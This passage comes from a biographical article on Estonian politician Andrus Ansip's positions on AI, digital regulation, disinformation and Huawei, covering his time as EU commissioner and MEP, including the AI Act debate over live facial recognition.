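He was less dismissive of a universal basic income, a regular equal payment to every citizen whether or not they work. Asked whether the Commission was considering one, he answered "not yet". His reason was that smartphones and tablets had created more work by making people available around the clock, and automation could do the same. This does not follow, because longer hours for people with jobs do not help those who have lost theirs.

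### Should a robot have rights?

At the launch of the AI strategy on 25 April 2018, a journalist asked Ansip whether robots would take over in Brussels and have human rights. He replied that he already had several robots and one was cleaning his apartment while he spoke. "I don't think my vacuum cleaner has to get human rights," he said, and he did not expect it to do his job better than he did (Embling, in *I won't be replaced by robot vacuum cleaner, quips EU commissioner*).

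It was a joke, and it would be unfair to read it as a forecast of AI's abilities. But there was a real dispute behind the question. Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" was closer to the legal status of a company, which can be sued but has no human rights. Earlier in April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics had urged the Commission in an open letter to reject it. They thought Parliament had overrated robots' abilities. They also argued that neither existing legal model fitted, because a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and a robot with the status of a company would not have people behind it, as a company always does.

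Ansip's answer dealt with human rights and left liability aside. He left the Commission's serious reply to Bieńkowska.

### Money, data and the fear of falling behind

Ansip called Europe a world leader in robotics in his 2016 article, but he was much less confident about AI. In a speech in Brussels on 10 April, almost certainly in 2018, when European governments signed their AI declaration, he said there was "quite some ground to catch up" and that Europe would have no digital future without adequate investment in technologies such as AI and blockchain (Central Banking's *Investment key to Europe's digital future, says Commission's Ansip*).

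Two weeks later, he compared AI to the steam engine and electricity when he presented the strategy and its €20 billion target. The press release, which LINO's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces, also called data the raw material for most AI. Ansip used that phrase in December 2018, when he presented the Coordinated Plan and gave the example of countries pooling health data to improve cancer diagnosis. He also said AI was "not a nice-to-have", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence*. None of this was distinctively his, as the European Commission made the steam and electricity comparison in the strategy, and Gabriel compared AI to electricity in the December announcement.

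The comparison supports helping ordinary companies adopt AI. Steam and electricity changed whole economies, including those of countries that had invented neither, because factories and households everywhere could use them. The comparison gives weaker support to the claim that Europe had to build the leading systems itself. For that, Ansip would have needed a further argument, such as the danger of depending on foreign suppliers, which he did make about telecoms equipment.

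His position on AI funding hardly changed after he left the Commission. In May 2022, when he was following Parliament's report on AI for his political group, he said the EU "must significantly increase its investments in AI" to have competitive products (Renew Europe, *European Parliament endorses Roadmap to make the EU an Artificial Intelligence leader*, 2022).

### Ethics, markets and new law

In an interview with the news site Euractiv published on 23 January 2019, Ansip said, "Liberalism, for me, is about Hayek, about Friedman" (Stolton's *Ansip uncovered*). Both economists distrusted state control of the economy, and Ansip was generally wary of it in technology too. In his 2016 article, he asked for rules that protected privacy, safety and personal data but were not "so heavy-handed as to stifle innovation". As commissioner, he told Estonian politicians that people had already embraced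 the sharing economy, in which they offer rooms or car rides through apps, and that parliament should remove the barriers to it. He assured them that the Commission had no plans "to kill innovation by over-regulating" (Riigikogu's *Palling*).

Ansip was not against regulation in principle, and much of his work in Brussels was on laws. But several of the main ones, on roaming, geo-blocking and the free flow of data, stopped companies or governments from dividing up the European market. A law controlling how companies build a new technology would have been a different kind of intervention.

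Ansip welcomed the expert group's ethics guidelines when they came out on 8 April 2019. "The ethical dimension of AI is not a luxury feature or an add-on," he said in a statement quoted by European Interest. He called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that could give Europe a competitive advantage because people would trust it.

For that to work, customers must be able to recognise trustworthy AI and be willing to pay for it. Voluntary guidelines don't help customers much in recognising it, since any company can claim to follow them. They also work best where good behaviour is profitable anyway. The usual argument for binding rules is that if a safeguard costs money and customers cannot see it, companies that leave it out will have lower costs than those that include it.

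Ansip did not ask for such rules in his statement, and the Commission's policy was to wait. In May 2018 Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, had told members of Parliament that the department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019 (Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*). Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reports that in April 2019 the Commission gave itself a year to see whether companies followed the guidelines or whether it needed to regulate. Ansip would leave before that year ended, so the decision fell to his successors. It is unclear whether he personally wanted an AI law in 2019.

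His views on social media suggest how he may have approached the question. Stolton asked whether the Commission would regulate if the platforms' voluntary code against disinformation failed. Ansip answered that regulation "always has to be a possible option", but he believed that the platforms took trust seriously because users who stopped trusting them would switch to something else. He probably overestimated how easily people switch, since someone whose friends and customers all use one network has a strong reason to stay even if they don't trust it.

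### Disinformation and Huawei

Ansip was far more alarmed about hostile governments. "Europe is at risk," he told Stolton, four months before the European elections. He put the budget of pro-Kremlin media at €1.1 billion a year and said that a "troll factory" in St Petersburg employed about a thousand people full-time. The EU's own team against Russian disinformation had 15 people and a new budget of €5 million, which he thought was not enough. Ansip disagreed when Stolton suggested that the Commission might be focusing too much on Russia.

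Ansip thought technology had made disinformation a worse problem. Moscow had also spread it during the Cold War, but now it could sway public opinion quickly. At a public discussion in Tallinn on 24 January 2019, he added that disinformation had become relatively cheap and that it was "very easy to target specific audiences and even individuals" (European Commission's *Citizens' Dialogue with Vice-President Andrus Ansip* (2019)). This was one of his better warnings, because programs that produce convincing text and images on demand have since become widely available and cut the cost further.

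The other threat was Chinese equipment in European networks. On 7 December 2018, the day he presented the Coordinated Plan, Ansip told a news conference that "we have to be worried" about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and similar companies. He said they had to cooperate with China's intelligence services, and spoke of "mandatory backdoors" (hidden ways into a device) and chips that could be used "to get our secrets" (The Baltic Times' *Estonian EU commissioner* (2018)). Less than a week earlier, Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at the request of the United States. Huawei said it was "surprised and disappointed" and denied being a security threat, according to Malay Mail (2018).

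In January he told the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, had created a risk of backdoors, and that member states should make their risk assessments as thorough as they could (The Phnom Penh Post's *EU may tighten rules against China's Huawei*). His argument was about what Beijing could order a company to do. He cited no backdoor that anyone had found, so his remarks justified checking the equipment more than they proved spying. He seems to have seen it that way too, since he told Stolton that he had been thinking of risk assessment, and called his December statement "very 'soft'". He also complained that Chinese state institutions would not use foreign hardware or software, and asked why China was then surprised at Europe's concern. In April 2019 China's premier, Li Keqiang, tried to calm these fears at a summit with the EU. Ansip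 said the next day that he was still concerned (South China Morning Post's *Top EU technology official still concerned about Beijing's access to data*).

### Loss of control

In all these cases the danger was people misusing technology. None of the articles, speeches and interviews described here discusses AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, and searches using *tehisintellekt*, one of the two Estonian words for AI, found no such statement by Ansip either. He may have addressed the subject elsewhere, for example in Parliament's debates on AI in October 2020, May 2022 and June 2023, where Parltrack's *70 Plenary speeches of Andrus ANSIP* lists contributions from him. His opinion on these risks is therefore unknown, and neither his optimism about jobs nor his joke about the vacuum cleaner is evidence of it.

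## In the European Parliament and after, 2019–2026

Ansip won a seat in the European Parliament in May 2019 and resigned from the Commission to take it up. EU law bars anyone from holding both jobs, and the new Parliament met on 2 July, four months before the Commission's term was due to end. In 2014 he had given up a seat in Parliament to join the Commission. By 2019 he had less reason to stay there, because most of his laws had passed and a second term was unlikely with the Reform Party in opposition in Estonia. The government there chose Kadri Simson of the Centre Party as Estonia's next commissioner.

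After the move, he could no longer propose laws. He was one of 751 members, or 705 after the United Kingdom left in 2020, and a member's influence depends largely on which laws they work on. Each bill goes to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur to draft Parliament's changes. Each of the other political groups names a "shadow rapporteur", who negotiates the wording with the rapporteur. The same people usually take part in the later negotiations with the Council. Other committees may send an opinion on the bill, but the lead committee does not have to follow it.

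### Committees and laws

Ansip sat on the internal market and consumer protection committee for all five years and was one of its vice-chairs from October 2020, according to the European Parliament's page *Andrus ANSIP*. This committee was the closest to his old portfolio because it deals with many of the rules for online services. He also spent eleven months on the petitions committee, which examines complaints from citizens, and was a substitute on the industry and research committee.

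His most important digital law was the Digital Markets Act of 2022, which he negotiated as Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur. It applies to the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own shopping service above its rivals' in search results, and it must let phone users install apps from other companies' stores. These rules control companies much more closely than the roaming or geo-blocking rules, but they fit his record fairly well because they are also meant to open a market to competitors.

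He had less influence on the European digital identity regulation, although he knew the subject better than most members. The regulation requires every EU country to offer a digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a voluntary phone app that lets people prove who they are, show documents such as a driving licence and sign contracts anywhere in the EU. Estonians had been doing much of this within Estonia since 2002 with a compulsory identity card. Ansip was rapporteur for his committee's opinion, adopted in September 2022, but the industry committee was in charge of the law, so he could only advise.

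Most of his other digital work was also on committee opinions. The European Parliament lists him as a shadow rapporteur for his committee's opinions on the EU's data strategy, the Media Freedom Act and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production in Europe. His published list of meetings includes one on semiconductors and one with Taiwan's office in Brussels about the island's 2024 election.

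Ansip had a stronger position on the Green Claims Directive, which was not a technology law. It was meant to make companies prove environmental claims, such as that a product is climate-neutral, before advertising them. Ansip and Cyrus Engerer, a Maltese Social Democrat, were joint rapporteurs, according to the European Parliament's list of adopted texts. Parliament approved their report on 12 March 2024, the day before it voted on the AI Act. This approval only set Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council.

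### The special committee on AI

From September 2020 to March 2022 Ansip also sat on the special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. Parliament had asked it to study how AI would affect the EU's economy, compare other countries' policies and draw up a plan for the years ahead. The committee could hold hearings and make recommendations, but it could not amend laws. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote its final report, and Ansip was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur.

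The committee adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to IEU Monitoring (2022). The full Parliament approved it on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

Members concluded that the EU was still far from being globally competitive in AI. They warned that if it stayed behind, undemocratic countries might set the technical standards that everyone else had to use. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) summarises their plan up to 2030. They wanted 75% of European companies to use cloud computing, big data and AI by then, and all cities to have 5G networks. They also asked for more money for research and for the EU's €7.6 billion Digital Europe programme. They opposed public funding for mass surveillance and social scoring, and worried about autonomous weapons.

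They argued that rules should depend on what a system is used for and how much harm it could do. They also wanted new digital laws to be regulations, which apply directly in every EU country. Each government writes its own version of a directive, so a company selling across the EU may face 27 variants. Ansip had spent five years at the Commission trying to remove such differences.

Ansip called the report "a good vision paper, which describes our ambitions and how to reach them". Geert Bourgeois, who followed it for the European Conservatives and Reformists, called it a missed opportunity and complained that compromises had obscured the message about competitiveness. It was fair to call the report a good vision paper, but generous to say that it described how to reach its ambitions. Much of the diagnosis was already in the Commission's 2018 strategy, and a resolution of this kind does not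 oblige the Commission or national governments to pay for anything.

The report also came too late to influence whether the EU would have an AI law, since the Commission had already proposed one in April 2021. The committee probably mattered more as training for the people who later worked on that law. Its chair, Dragoș Tudorache, became one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the AI Act and later said the committee had left members better prepared. Svenja Hahn, who had coordinated Renew Europe's work on the committee, spoke for the group when Parliament debated the Act. Ansip was not one of the Act's negotiators.

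### The AI Act

The AI Act sets duties according to the risk of each use and bans uses that pose a "clear risk to fundamental rights", as SCL's *European Parliament agrees AI Act* (2024) explains. Governments may not score citizens on their behaviour, for example. Software that ranks job applicants is allowed but counts as high-risk. Its maker must look for possible harms, check the data it was trained on, keep technical records and design it so that a person can understand and overrule its results. A customer-service chatbot mainly has to make clear that it is a machine, and a spam filter faces almost no new rules. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The voluntary guidelines of 2019 also covered human oversight, reliability and transparency, but companies could ignore them without penalty. A company that breaks the Act can be fined or made to withdraw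 its product.

Ansip's main recorded statement on the law is a written one that Parliament attached to its debate of 13 June 2023. He began by saying that AI in Europe should be safe and transparent, respect privacy and remain under human control. He devoted the rest to the dispute over live facial recognition in public places, where cameras scan the faces of people walking past and software compares them with a list of wanted people.

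The committees had proposed to ban this completely. Ansip wanted to allow it, with a court's permission, to prevent especially serious crimes or solve grave ones. This put him closer to the centre-right European People's Party than to his own group's speaker. Hahn told the chamber that such surveillance was familiar from China and had no place in the EU, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023).

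Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the European People's Party, made the best case for an exception. He said that among abducted children who do not survive, 76% die within three hours of disappearing. The committees' text let police search recorded footage after a crime, under a judge's control, but that could be too late for an abducted child.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Greens' group, responded to the idea of a court safeguard by arguing that thousands of people are wanted under judges' orders at any time, so the cameras would end up running permanently. He also said that up to 99% of the matches in such surveillance were false. His objection is serious because a court can limit whom the police are looking for, but the system still has to scan everybody who passes. A workable exception therefore also needs limits on where and for how long the cameras run, which Ansip's short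 statement did not mention.

He also made an economic argument, writing that nobody in Europe would develop the technology if nobody could use it, and that with a total ban Europe would give up on yet another promising digital technology. This was exaggerated, because the proposed ban covered live identification in public places, and companies could still sell facial recognition for unlocking phones or checking passports.

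Parliament kept the full ban when it voted the next day. In the negotiations that followed, the Council got much of it removed, and the result was close to what Ansip had wanted:

| | Ansip, June 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Allowed as an exception | Banned | Allowed as an exception, if national law permits it |
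| Purpose | Preventing especially serious crimes and solving grave ones | None | Finding missing people and certain victims, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Permission | From a court | None possible | From a court or an independent authority; in urgent cases police may start first and apply within 24 hours |
| Limits on place and time | Not mentioned | Not needed | Required |

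He should not be credited with this outcome, because the Commission had included similar exceptions in its 2021 proposal and national governments wanted to keep them. His statement shows where he stood, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

His remark about human control is the closest he came in these sources to discussing the loss of control of AI, but it was one clause in a sentence that went on to privacy. Others in the same debate spoke explicitly about AI as a threat to human survival, which Ansip did not address. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with those odds. Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal from Ansip's own group, mentioned the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat.

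On 13 March 2024 Parliament approved the final AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Kroet, 2024, *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority*). Renew Europe's members voted 80 to 2 in favour, with 7 abstaining and 13 not voting (HowTheyVote.eu, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Ansip probably voted with the large majority of his group, but the group's totals do not show how he voted.

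AI was a small part of Ansip's work in Parliament. Parltrack lists 70 plenary contributions by him. Three were to debates with AI in the title, one of which also covered several other digital subjects, and six were to debates with Russia or Ukraine in the title. This is a thin record on AI for someone who had presented the EU's first AI strategy, though his work on the Digital Markets Act partly explains it, since Parliament was dealing with that law during the same years as the special committee.

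The AI Act became law in 2024, but its most demanding part, the duties for high-risk systems, does not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The maker of the recruitment software will have to meet these duties more than eight and a half years after the voluntary guidelines appeared.

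### After Brussels

Later in March 2024 Ansip unexpectedly announced that he would not stand in the European election that June. He left Parliament when its term ended on 15 July, after almost ten years in EU politics.

He still comments on Estonian politics. In May 2026 the parties were looking for a candidate for the autumn presidential election, and Kristen Michal, the prime minister and Reform Party chairman, had suggested bringing back former president Kersti Kaljulaid. Members of the party's parliamentary group doubted that she could win. On 19 May ERR News (2026) reported that Ansip considered the incumbent, Alar Karis, a worthy candidate who had earned the public's trust, although some of Karis's interviews had caused controversy.

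Ansip was closer to public opinion than his party's leader was. In a poll published five days earlier, 70% of respondents preferred Karis to Kaljulaid, and 15% preferred Kaljulaid. But Estonia's parliament gets the first chance to elect the president. Kristina Kallas, chair of the Reform Party's coalition partner Eesti 200, said the next day that Karis did not have enough support in parliament to stay in office.
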